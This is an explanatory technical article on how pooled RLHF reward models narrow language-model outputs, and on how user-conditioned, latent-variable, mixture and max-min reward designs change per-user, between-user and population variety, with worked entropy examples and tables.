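# User-conditioned and multi-head reward models and the variety of language model outputs

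## How one shared reward narrows outputs, and what the alternatives change

A reward model is a statistical model that gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, and developers fit a reward model to those picks, then train a large language model to write answers that score highly. The standard version combines everyone's comparisons, and the resulting *pooled reward model* gives an answer the same score whoever asked for it. Researchers have also proposed designs that score an answer differently for each user or group, and others that keep several reward models and train the language model for the group that fares worst.

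Language models tend to give a narrower range of answers after this kind of training. The reward is one of several causes. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of diversity through one family of models and found that in one branch most of it came earlier, from fine-tuning on example answers. But the reward is the cause that a different reward model could change, and its effect has a simple mathematical form.

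### From comparisons to a score

The usual recipe, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set it out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. This is the *reference model*. It produces two answers, A and B, to each prompt, and a human labeller marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, then links the marks to scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that a person picks A over B with probability

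P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the two rewards are equal, A has an even chance of being picked. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises that to about 73%, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its weights to make the labellers' picks as probable as possible under the formula. Only the gap between two rewards matters, so rewards of 100 and 50 fit a set of picks exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0.

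Next comes the language model. In training it goes by the name *policy*, written π, because it amounts to a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the *KL penalty*. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without a penalty the policy could collapse onto single high-scoring answers.

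### What happens to a small difference in reward

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Add a Lagrange multiplier that holds the total probability at one, set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, and the logarithm of the new probability comes out as the logarithm of the old one, plus r/β, plus a constant. The trained policy is the reference model with an exponential tilt towards reward.

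The tilt is easiest to see by comparing two answers, because Z(x) cancels:

odds of A against B = reference odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose labellers pick A over B only 55 times in 100, a reward gap of 0.2 under Bradley-Terry, and the reference model writes A and B equally often. With β at 1, the trained policy writes A 55% of the time, matching the labellers. With β at 0.1 it writes A 88% of the time, and with β at 0.05, 98%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this kind of calculation that common settings make the optimal distribution narrow, so even a perfect optimiser produces a narrow one. The conference version (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.001 as an example of a low β, at which the odds in favour of A in this example are a number with 87 digits.

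They also point out that when two answers receive the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the trained policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. If the reference model wrote A nine times as often as B, the trained policy does too, at any β, and further optimisation will not make B more likely relative to A.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pull towards few answers to maximising average reward. The penalty counteracts that pull, but how well it does so depends on careful tuning. This seems a fairer description than the one in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which proves that the optimal policy gives some probability to every answer the reference model allows, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it shows only that those probabilities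 are above zero, and an answer with a probability of one in 10^87 will practically never be sampled. Real networks may produce less variety than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid, and a network that cannot represent the ideal distribution. When β is small, any advantage in the share of valid answers outweighs closeness to the reference model, and the reachable policies with the highest share tend to repeat a few safe outputs.

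### One score for people who disagree

So far, this section has not considered differences between labellers. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) show what changes when labellers disagree. In their example, some users prefer detailed answers and others prefer concise ones.

If 60 people in 100 always pick the long answer and 40 always pick the short one, the pooled data look the same as if every person picked the long answer 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for such varying choices, so the fit gives the long answer a reward about 0.4 higher for everyone. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that writes both lengths equally often, the policy writes the long answer 98 times in 100, and the 40 people who prefer short answers almost never get one. If people are evenly split instead,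 the reward gap is zero, the policy keeps the reference model's mixture, and each user gets the wrong length half the time.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) state in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the target of the pooled fit is generally the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. They tested this on film reviews with GPT-2, a small language model. A simulated majority, 80% of the data, preferred positive sentiment, and a simulated minority preferred brevity. The trained model wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. In another test, with a larger model and two simulated groups of users, the pooled reward model predicted the minority's choices 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size. When the majority was ten times larger, accuracy for the minority fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

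Comparisons also record only which answer a person prefers, not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on the pooled comparisons therefore scores Pell Grant information lower, which helps the majority a little and greatly harms the students who need it. Suppose 80% of users gain one unit each from removing the information and 20% lose ten. Users are worse off on average, but the comparisons favour removal by four to one.

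Siththaranjan and colleagues call the labeller's identity *hidden context*, meaning something that affects the comparisons but isn't given to the reward model. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of winning against the others. RLHF then shifts nearly all of the language model's probability to the top-ranked answer.

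### The alternative designs

In addition to the prompt and the answer, a *user-conditioned reward model* takes a description of the user or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the user). The same model can then score the same long answer high for one user and low for another.

Latent-variable models are meant to adapt the reward to each user without a user profile. In the version by Poddar and colleagues, an encoder network infers a *latent preference variable*, z, from a few of the user's past comparisons. This variable is an unobserved vector that represents the user's tastes. The reward model uses z to score answers, and the policy can also take z as an input.

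A *mixture of reward models* has a separate model for each inferred group of people. Chakraborty and colleagues fit theirs by assigning each person to the model that best explains that person's choices, refitting each model to its group's choices, and repeating until the groups stop changing.

A *multi-head reward model* is one shared network with several scoring outputs, or heads, which the system selects or weights for each user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) uses a similar design, which combines a set of reward "experts" in a way specific to each user.

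*Max-min aggregation* is a way to use several rewards, however developers obtained them. It trains one policy to raise the expected reward of whichever group the policy serves worst.

User-conditioned, latent-variable, mixture and multi-head reward models can all produce many *conditional policies*, each of which is the distribution over answers that one user or group receives. Max-min training produces a single policy for everybody. The choice of reward model does not determine whether training produces many policies or one. Chakraborty and colleagues fit a mixture and then train one max-min policy on it, because they want a single model that treats groups fairly.

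*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* lists the main ways to turn a personal reward into personal output. Developers can train a whole policy for each user, which is expensive, or keep only a small user-specific part, such as a thin layer of extra weights. They can also leave a shared policy unchanged and use the user's reward to steer it word by word as it generates. Another option is best-of-N sampling, in which the shared policy generates N candidates and the user's reward is used to select one. Steering and selection depend heavily on the shared policy. For example, if all N candidates are long, a user who likes short answers gets a long one. Separate policies have a milder version of the same limit. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) frames the problem as one policy per user around a single fixed reference model and allows only answers to which that model gives some probability,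 so all users' answers come from the same set.

### Three kinds of variety

*Per-user variety* is how much answers differ when one user sends the same prompt repeatedly. *Between-user variety* is how much the distribution of answers to that prompt differs from user to user. *Population variety* is how much the answers differ when all users' answers are pooled. With entropy as the measure, population variety is the sum of the other two.

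These kinds of variety are easy to confuse. In the earlier example, the population splits evenly between people who prefer long answers and people who prefer short ones. A pooled policy that chooses either length with equal probability for each request gives every user both lengths, so per-user variety is high and there is no between-user variety. A conditional policy that always gives users the length they prefer has no per-user variety in length and a great deal between users. Half of all answers are long under both policies, so someone who looked only at the combined output could not tell them apart, though the users could.

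Losing per-user variety hurts people who want several ideas from one prompt, such as a novelist looking for a plot. Karouzos and colleagues point out that it also hurts some methods for solving hard problems, which draw many attempts from a model and gain nothing if the attempts are all alike. When between-user variety is lost, people with minority tastes or needs get the majority's answer, as the students did in the Pell Grant example. The loss of population variety is harder for any one user to notice. Dhingra's (2026) survey of how researchers judge variation in model output, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, describes erasure, in which some groups vanish from generated text, and reports evidence that people who write with language models produce work that resembles other people's.

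More variety is not always better, as Dhingra explains. A question about the capital of France has one answer, and a model should refuse to give dangerous dosages every time. In an open-ended conversation, different users should get different responses, while a single user may reasonably expect consistency. Low per-user variety can therefore be what someone wanted, such as answers that are always short, or a loss, such as the same short story every time. Between-user variety can also be harmful, since a system could score well on it by giving each group responses that match a stereotype of that group.

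### Measuring it

To measure variety, researchers mostly start by sampling many answers to one prompt; Karouzos and colleagues sample 16. *Embedding distance* represents the meaning of each answer as a vector and averages the distance between pairs. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing. The *effective number of distinct answers*, or Vendi Score, uses the same vectors and ranges from 1 if the 16 answers are identical to 16 if they have nothing in common. *Entropy* measures how evenly answers are spread over a set of categories. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) computes it for generated stories labeled by attributes such as location. Counts of distinct word sequences take less computation but can mislead, because a model can raise the count by rephrasing the same idea.

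These measures capture variety between users only if the experiment varies the user. In slides for a 2024 conference, Kirk and Mediratta distinguish per-input from cross-input diversity, but cross-input diversity compares answers to different prompts, not answers to different people who give the same prompt. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes two common ways to simulate a population with a language model. Researchers can raise the sampling temperature, which makes every draw more random, or put facts about a person's identity into the prompt. Only the second gives different simulated people different output distributions.

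Conditional rewards do the same thing through training, and the formula for the optimal policy still applies to each user, with that user's reward in place of the pooled one. The exponential tilt remains and may get steeper, because averaging over people who disagree keeps the pooled reward gap small. Someone who picks the long answer 95 times in 100 has a reward gap of about 2.9, against 0.4 for the pooled population that split 60 to 40. At a β of 0.1, this difference raises the odds of the long answer from 58 to one to about six trillion to one. It is therefore unclear whether serving different groups separately keeps the variety of the whole population, or whether each conditional policy collapses as sharply as the shared one and leaves the population with about as many answers as it has groups.

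## Theory: what conditioning on the user can and cannot preserve

Policies conditioned on the user can each produce a narrow range of answers and still be varied when taken together. This combined variety depends on how much users' favourite answers differ, and entropy measures it exactly.

### Splitting population variety in two

Take a single prompt. Let p(u) be the share of requests that come from user or group u, and let π_u(y) be the probability that u receives answer y. The answers that the whole population receives then follow the mixture

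p(y) = sum over u of p(u) × π_u(y)

The entropy of a distribution is the average value of −log(probability) over the answers it produces. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit, and 1,024 equally likely answers have 10 bits. For any user and any answer,

−log p(y) = −log π_u(y) + log(π_u(y) / p(y))

because π_u(y) cancels on the right. Averaging both sides over users and the answers they receive gives

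H(Y) = H(Y | U) + I(U; Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of all users' answers pooled together, and it measures population variety. H(Y | U) is the average entropy of the conditional policies, and it measures per-user variety. I(U; Y), the *mutual information* between user and answer, measures between-user variety. It equals the average KL divergence of the users' distributions from the population mixture, so it is never negative and is zero only when every user gets the same distribution.

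The mutual information I(U; Y) is also the amount by which seeing the answer reduces uncertainty about the user. This reduction can't exceed the initial uncertainty, so I(U; Y) is at most H(U), the entropy of the user variable. With K groups, H(U) is at most log K. Between-user variety reaches log K only if the groups are equally large and no two groups ever receive the same answer.

Suppose a reference model writes 1,024 plots equally often when someone asks for a story, and developers then train a conditional policy for each of ten groups. If training leaves each group with a single plot, the population has at most ten plots, or 3.3 bits of entropy, down from 10. If each group keeps eight plots, the population has at most 80. Conditioning on ten groups can multiply the effective number of plots by at most ten, so any further variety has to come from within each conditional policy.

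This bound is loose for a system that treats every user separately, since a million users have an entropy of up to 20 bits. The rewards impose a tighter limit, because when β is small, two users with the same favourite answer get almost the same policy, however different their histories are.

The KL penalty itself does nothing to encourage differences between users. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* rewrites the negative of the penalty as the policy's entropy plus the average log-probability of its answers under the reference model. For a conditional policy, that is a bonus for per-user variety only. The same algebra as before shows what happens on average across users:

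average of KL(π_u ‖ π_ref) = KL(p ‖ π_ref) + I(U; Y)

For a given population mixture, each unit of between-user variety (in natural logarithms) therefore adds β to the penalty. Training produces this variety only where it raises users' rewards by more than the added penalty. Lowering β reduces the penalty for differences between users, but it also lets each user's policy sharpen.

### Two groups with opposite tastes

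Suppose 70% of users prefer style A and 30% prefer style B. Each group picks its own style in 90% of comparisons, and the reference model writes both styles equally often.

Within a group, the odds in favour of the preferred style are 9 to 1, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2. In the pooled data, people pick A in 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% of comparisons, so the gap is only about 0.66. With an even reference model, dividing the gap by β raises the odds to the power 1/β, so β = 0.5 squares them. The pooled odds go from 1.94 to 3.8, and the pooled policy produces A about 79% of the time. Each group's odds go from 9 to 81, and its policy produces the preferred style about 99% of the time. Weighted by group size, the two group policies produce A in 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 1%, or about 70%, of outputs.

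| β | Pooled policy, A/B | Pooled entropy (bits) | Conditional policy, own/other style | Per-user entropy (bits) | Between-user (bits) | Population mix, A/B | Population entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58/42 | 0.98 | 75/25 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 60/40 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 66/34 | 0.92 | 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 66/34 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 79/21 | 0.74 | 99/1 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 70/30 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 99.9/0.1 | 0.01 | about 100/0 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 70/30 | 0.88 |

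At β = 0.5, each user sees much less variety under the conditional policies than under the pooled policy (0.10 bits against 0.74), but the population as a whole sees more (0.89 against 0.74). At β = 0.1, the pooled policy writes style B about once in 760 answers. Each conditional policy favours its group's preferred style by odds of about 3.5 billion to one, but the population still gets a 70/30 mixture because the two groups prefer different styles.

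The advantage holds only when the penalty is weak. At β = 1, the conditional policies combined exactly match the pooled policy. At β = 2, their combined output is slightly less varied than the pooled policy's.

A policy can achieve high average utility while serving the minority poorly. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* defends pooled RLHF by comparing users' average utility with the best possible average. It attributes the exponentially large shortfalls found in earlier work to a mismatch between the reference policy and the distribution that generated the preference data. If both groups here care equally about style, the single policy with the highest average utility always writes A, so a pooled policy can do well on this measure while almost never writing B.

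When the groups are equal in size, as in the earlier example of long and short answers, the pooled policy and the population mixture are both 50/50 at every β, so conditioning adds no population variety. It only matches each style to the users who prefer it. With β at 0.5, a user gets the wrong style in 1 of 82 answers instead of half of them.

Conditioning can even reduce population variety. Suppose 75% of users pick A in 60% of comparisons, and the other 25% pick B in 80%. The pooled data happen to split evenly again (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%), because the smaller group's strong preference balances the larger group's weak one, so the pooled policy keeps its full bit of entropy. With conditioning at β = 0.1, the larger group's mild preference becomes a 98/2 policy and the smaller group almost always gets B. The population mixture is then 74/26, or 0.83 bits.

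Conditional policies also can't preserve disagreement about how much better one answer is than another. If two groups both favour A, but one picks it 90% of the time and the other 60%, their rewards differ, yet both get A in at least 98% of answers at β = 0.1.

### The part of the reward that everyone shares

Users who disagree about style may agree about a great deal else. Write each user's reward as a part s(y) that is the same for everyone plus a part d_u(y) that is specific to the user. The optimal conditional policy becomes

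π_u(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(s(y)/β) × exp(d_u(y)/β)

The first two factors don't depend on the user. The result is the same as if developers had trained one policy on the shared reward and then used it as the reference model for every user.

Each style in the 70/30 population could also come in two layouts, a list and continuous prose, which the reference model uses equally often. If everyone slightly prefers lists, by the same reward gap of 0.2 as in the first example of the exponential tilt, then at β = 0.1 every user gets a list 88% of the time. The entropy of the layout falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits both for each user and for the population, because users don't differ in their layout preference and so can't make up the loss. At β = 0.05, only 0.13 bits remain.

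At β = 0.1, the population keeps 0.88 bits of variety in style and 0.53 bits in layout, or about 1.4 of the 2 bits it had at the start. Almost all of the variety in style is between users, while all of the variety in layout is within each user's outputs. Researchers who measured only style would conclude that conditioning had preserved nearly all the variety, and those who measured only layout would conclude that it had no effect.

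Some of this shared sharpening is desirable, since nearly everyone wants answers that are correct and readable. But the formula applies equally to shared preferences that have little to do with quality. If people in every group slightly prefer familiar plots, a perfect user-conditioned reward model will learn that preference for each group, and every conditional policy will shift towards such plots. A shared preference can also override a personal one, so that a user gets A when their own leaning towards B is weaker than the shared reward's advantage for A.

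### A target that is narrow by construction

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that developers should see KL-penalised training as distribution matching. They show that each gradient step on the objective also reduces the KL divergence between the policy and its target, the exponential solution. Better optimisation, more computation and cleaner data therefore bring each conditional policy closer to its target, even if that target is narrow.

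A policy conditioned on the user, like a pooled one, keeps the reference model's odds between answers with equal rewards. If a user likes ten stories equally, the policy will therefore produce them equally often only if the reference model did.

When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one the optimal policy favors. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, an answer with a reward of 0.75 is about seven times as likely under the reference model as an answer with a reward of 1. The two are equally likely under the optimal policy when β equals the reward gap divided by the difference in log-probabilities, or 0.132. The policy favors the more common answer when β is above that value and the higher-reward answer when it is below. In their simulation, the preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted.

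They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the model already favoured.

Researchers disagree about whether a different penalty would help. The usual penalty is the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the policy's answers, while the *forward* version averages over the reference model's. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the field has neglected the choice of divergence as a way to maintain diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues, however, argue that both versions tend to specify concentrated target distributions under common settings. Their formula for the forward version's target is π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant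 that makes the probabilities sum to one.

In the two-group example at β = 0.1, the forward formula gives a pooled policy of 93/7, while the reverse formula gives 99.9/0.1. Both policies are concentrated, as GX-Chen and colleagues say, but the forward one produces the minority's style about fifty times as often. The choice of divergence matters more in this case than their summary suggests, although the majority's style dominates under both.

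Their remedy selects all answers above a quality threshold and raises the reward of those the reference model rarely writes, by just enough to make every selected answer equally likely in the optimal policy. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often. On creative questions, a small chat model gave 4.0 distinct answers per question before training, 3.9 to 4.0 after standard training, and 4.1 or 4.6 with the changed reward, depending on the form of the penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the smaller gain could be noise, and diversity measured with embeddings was no better than under standard training. The experiments used one reward model for all users, but in principle the same change could give each user an even spread over the answers that user considers good.

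### Preference collapse

An accurate reward for each user would fix only the part of the problem that comes from averaging people who disagree. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the standard objective distorts preferences even when the reward model is perfect. They want a policy to write each answer with probability proportional to exp(r), so that if 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, the model recommends apples 70% of the time. Standard training instead raises people's odds of choosing A over B to the power 1/β and multiplies them by the reference odds, so the policy matches people's choices in general only if β is 1 and the reference model writes both answers equally often. With no penalty, the model always gives the majority's answer, even if preferences are split 51/49. Xiao and colleagues call it *preference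 collapse* when, in extreme cases, the model practically disregards minority preferences.

A reference model that strongly favours one answer can cause preference collapse even at β = 1. If 60% of people prefer B, but the reference model writes A 99 times as often as B, the policy's odds in favour of A are 99 × 40/60, or 66 to 1, so B appears in only about 1.5% of answers. Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove this bias.

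To find out whether reference models are this lopsided, they drew pairs of answers from two openly available language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities within each pair. One answer was often vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. They suggest this is probably because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens (words or parts of words), so it shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. This weakens the evidence somewhat, because a particular long answer can be very improbable even if the model often expresses the same view in other words. A lopsided comparison between two texts therefore does not imply an equally lopsided comparison between two opinions.

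Where the imbalance is real, it changes what conditioning can achieve. Suppose the reference model in the 70/30 example writes A 99 times as often as B, and the minority's reward favours B by 9 to 1. At β = 1, minority users get B only 8% of the time, and B makes up less than 3% of all answers. They get B 45% of the time at β = 0.5 and almost always at β = 0.1, which brings B up to 30% of all answers. A weak penalty lets the minority overcome the reference model's bias towards A, but it also removes variety from each user's answers, so no single value of β avoids both problems here.

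Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of strength 1, and prove that the optimal policy then matches the reward model's preferences. Applied directly to text, the method did badly because most possible strings of tokens are gibberish. OPT-1.3B's *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable its output is, rose to about 2,340, compared with about 7 under standard training. They therefore use the entropy bonus only for answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57.

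However, the measured entropy of Llama-2-7B's output was lower with this method (0.79) than with standard RLHF (1.05). Matching people's preferences on pairs of answers evidently doesn't guarantee more varied text. It also doesn't ensure that users get the style they prefer. A pooled policy that matched the 70/30 population perfectly would write B for 34% of requests, regardless of who asked. Combining the method with a user-conditioned reward would give each user their preferred style 90% of the time without changing the population's overall mixture.

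### When training is imperfect or the user is unknown

All these calculations assume that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the exact optimum. Xiao and colleagues state both assumptions as working hypotheses. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* points out that, in practice, developers do not always include an explicit KL penalty and rarely train until the policy stops changing. If training stops early, the policy can be more varied than its target. It may also be less well adapted to the user, because the differences between conditional policies had less time to develop.

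Training can also produce a narrower policy than the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyses idealised training on average reward, in which the update to an answer is proportional to its current probability times its *advantage*. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the current average. Suppose a policy writes correct answer A 50% of the time, correct answer B 30% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. With rewards of 1 and 0, both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, but A's update is 0.10 and B's is 0.06, so A's lead over B grows. The effect fades as wrong answers disappear, and there is no update if every answer scores the same.

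This mechanism could help explain why almost every standard run in the 1-or-2 task collapsed, even though the exact optimum would have kept the reference model's odds. A penalty can sometimes counteract it. In a simulation with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded regions, *On-Policy Self-Distillation* found that GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, kept both regions for any β above zero. But a policy over 100 actions is much easier to train than a language model, so the simulation is weak evidence about what happens in practice.

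A policy for many users must also learn to use its information about the user. If it doesn't, everyone gets the same distribution of outputs and between-user variety is zero, even with a perfect reward model.

Errors in the reward also matter because the exponential magnifies them. If someone with no preference between two styles makes 20 comparisons, there is an 82% chance that the choices split 11 to 9 or more unevenly. If developers fit a reward to this person's choices alone, an 11–9 split produces a policy that uses the favoured style 88% of the time at β = 0.1. Across many indifferent users, such errors would push some policies towards one style and some towards the other. Outputs would still vary across the population, and noise in the users' choices would look like differences in taste.

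The calculations also assume that the system knows which group a user belongs to. If it infers the group from past choices, the answer can carry no more information about the user than the inferred variable does. In posterior collapse, a training failure in which that variable carries no information, between-user variety is zero and the reward model can only represent pooled preferences. Partial information can still produce an extreme policy. In the 70/30 example, if the system is 80% sure that a user prefers A, it should expect that user to pick A in 74% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then favors A by about 35,000 to one, so the remaining doubt has no visible effect on the answers.

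Finally, suppose the system makes a new guess about the user's group for each request, is right 80% of the time for both groups, and always writes in the style of the group it guessed. Between-user variety falls from 0.88 bits to 0.24. Population variety rises from 0.88 bits to 0.96 because the mistakes bring the overall mix of styles closer to even, at 62/38. The system scores better on population variety even though a fifth of its answers are now in the wrong style.

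## Theory: what protecting the worst-served group does to variety

A conditional policy needs information about who is asking. Developers who lack that information, or who want one model for everyone, must choose a single policy for people who disagree. Max-min aggregation chooses the policy under which the worst-served group does as well as possible. Chakraborty and colleagues motivate it with a theorem about how badly a pooled reward can serve a distinctive minority.

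### What the impossibility theorem bounds

Let π_u be the policy that is optimal for group u's own reward. The group's *alignment gap* is what it loses, in expected reward minus the KL penalty, by getting the pooled policy instead of π_u. Chakraborty and colleagues give a lower bound:

alignment gap of u ≥ constant × ε × (1 − share of u)

The share is the group's weight in the comparison data, and the constant depends on β and properties of the reward model. The distinctiveness ε comes from the *total variation distance* between two groups' choice probabilities, which for a single pair of answers is the difference in how often the two groups pick A. With only two groups, ε is this distance. With more groups, ε is how much further group u is from some comparison group than any other group is. In the 70/30 example, the groups pick A in 90% and 10% of comparisons, so ε is 0.8, and ε × (1 − share)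 is 0.24 for the majority and 0.56 for the minority.

The pooled fit reproduces average tastes, so the pooled reward is far from the reward of a small group with unusual tastes, and a policy trained on the pooled reward loses reward for that group. The proof sketch squares the distance between the two rewards but the final bound does not, so the guarantee may be weaker than the printed one when ε is small. Both versions of the bound rise as the group's tastes become more distinctive and fall as its share grows.

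The theorem is about lost reward and puts no bound on the entropy of the output. Writing r_u as β log(π_u / π_ref) plus a constant gives the exact gap for any policy π:

alignment gap of u = β × KL(π ‖ π_u)

This is a distance from one group's ideal policy, which may itself be very narrow, so a group's loss can be small even when the outputs have almost no variety. In the 70/30 example at β = 0.1, the pooled policy has 0.01 bits of entropy, and the majority loses 0.002 units of reward while the minority loses 2.19. If the two groups were equal in size, the pooled policy would have one bit of entropy and each group would lose about 1.03 units.

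The exact formula also shows that a group's gap is zero only if the policy equals the group's ideal policy, π_u. When two groups have different ideal policies, any single policy leaves at least one of them with a loss, however developers combine the rewards. Max-min training can change which group bears the loss, but it can't eliminate the loss for both.

### One weighted reward, one exponential tilt

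Max-min training looks for the policy that maximises

(lowest average r_u(y) of any group u) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The lowest of several numbers is also their lowest possible weighted average, so a minimum over weights λ_u, which are non-negative and sum to one, can replace the minimum over groups. The objective is then linear in the weights and concave in the policy. As Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, point out, Sion's minimax theorem then allows the maximum and the minimum to change places. For fixed weights, what remains is the ordinary KL-penalised problem with one combined reward, and its solution has the familiar form:

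π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(sum over u of λ_u r_u(y) / β)

The best weights and this policy form a *saddle point*, meaning that no other policy scores higher under these weights and no other weights give this policy a lower score. Max-min aggregation therefore produces a single exponential tilt, as pooled RLHF does, and differs only in how it combines the rewards.

To find the weights, minimise the value that the best policy achieves for each choice of λ:

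D(λ) = β log(average over reference answers of exp(sum over u of λ_u r_u(y) / β))

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives a function of this kind for a related problem, training for helpfulness under safety constraints, and proves that it is convex. The slope of D in the direction of λ_u is group u's expected reward under the current policy, so shifting weight from a well-served group to a badly served one lowers D. At the minimum, all groups with positive weight have the same expected reward, and no group has less.

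The algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues approaches this point by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest expected reward and taking one training step on that group's reward. Once that group has caught up, another becomes the worst off, and the algorithm trains on that group instead. The fraction of steps each group receives acts as its weight.

This calculation does not depend on group size. In the 70/30 example, suppose each group's reward is 2.2 for its own style and 0 for the other. The max-min policy then produces the two styles equally often, and each group loses 1.03. Population variety is 1 bit, compared with 0.01 bits for the pooled policy and 0.88 bits for the conditional policies. But all of it is per-user variety, and every user gets the wrong style half the time.

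### When one group takes all the weight

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues say that the max-min weights always fall on a single group. If so, developers could identify the least favourable reward model in advance and train on it alone. The resulting policy would be as narrow as that group's own.

An example with two opposed rewards refutes this. Suppose group 1 values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, group 2 values A at 0 and B at 1, and the reference model writes both equally often. At β = 0.1, D is 0.93 if either group has all the weight and 0.5 if they share it equally, so the minimum is at equal weights. Training on group 1's reward alone would produce A about 22,000 times as often as B and give group 2 an expected reward close to 0. Equal weights give each group an expected reward of 0.5.

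The remark is true of a fixed policy, for which the lowest weighted average puts all the weight on the worst-served group. But the policy changes with the weights, and D is convex and can have its minimum anywhere. The remark comes in a sketch of a possible application, and the main results of Huang and colleagues don't depend on it.

In some cases, all the weight falls on one group. Wang and colleagues note that if one reward is lower than the others for every answer, it largely determines the max-min policy. Sometimes fairness requires this. In the Pell Grant example, if keeping the information has a reward of 0 for everyone, the students who need it never do better than the other users. This group then gets all the weight and the policy keeps the information, provided the rewards reflect the size of the harm.

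A lopsided reference model can have the same effect when the penalty is strong. Suppose the reference produces A 99 times as often as B, with the opposed rewards above. At β = 0.1, weights of 0.27 on group 1 and 0.73 on group 2 restore an even split, whereas a pooled reward that scored A and B equally would keep the 99-to-1 odds. At β = 0.5, group 2 gets all the weight, but A still makes up 93% of outputs.

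### Adding a compromise

With two opposed answers, max-min keeps both, but a third answer that both groups find tolerable can change this. Let A be a long answer, B a short one and C one of medium length. Group 1 values A, B and C at 1, 0 and c, and group 2 values them at 0, 1 and c. The groups are equally large, the reference model writes all three answers equally often, and β is 0.1.

By symmetry, each group has a weight of one half. The combined reward is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and c for C, so the odds of C against either favourite are exp((c − 0.5) / 0.1). The table compares this policy with two conditional policies, one for each group.

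| Value of C to both groups | Max-min policy, A/B/C (%) | Max-min population variety (bits) | Conditional policy, own favourite/C (%) | Conditional per-user variety (bits) | Conditional population variety (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 42/42/16 | 1.47 | 99.7/0.2 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| 0.6 | 21/21/58 | 1.41 | 98/2 | 0.13 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 4.5/4.5/91 | 0.53 | 88/12 | 0.53 | 1.41 |

When C is worth 0.8, population variety is 0.53 bits under max-min and 1.41 bits with conditional policies. A single user gets about 0.53 bits of variety from either system. When C is worth 0.4 or 0.6, max-min gives more population variety than conditioning does, but many answers go to people who don't want them. At 0.4, users get an expected reward of 0.48 from the max-min policy and almost 1 from their own conditional policy.

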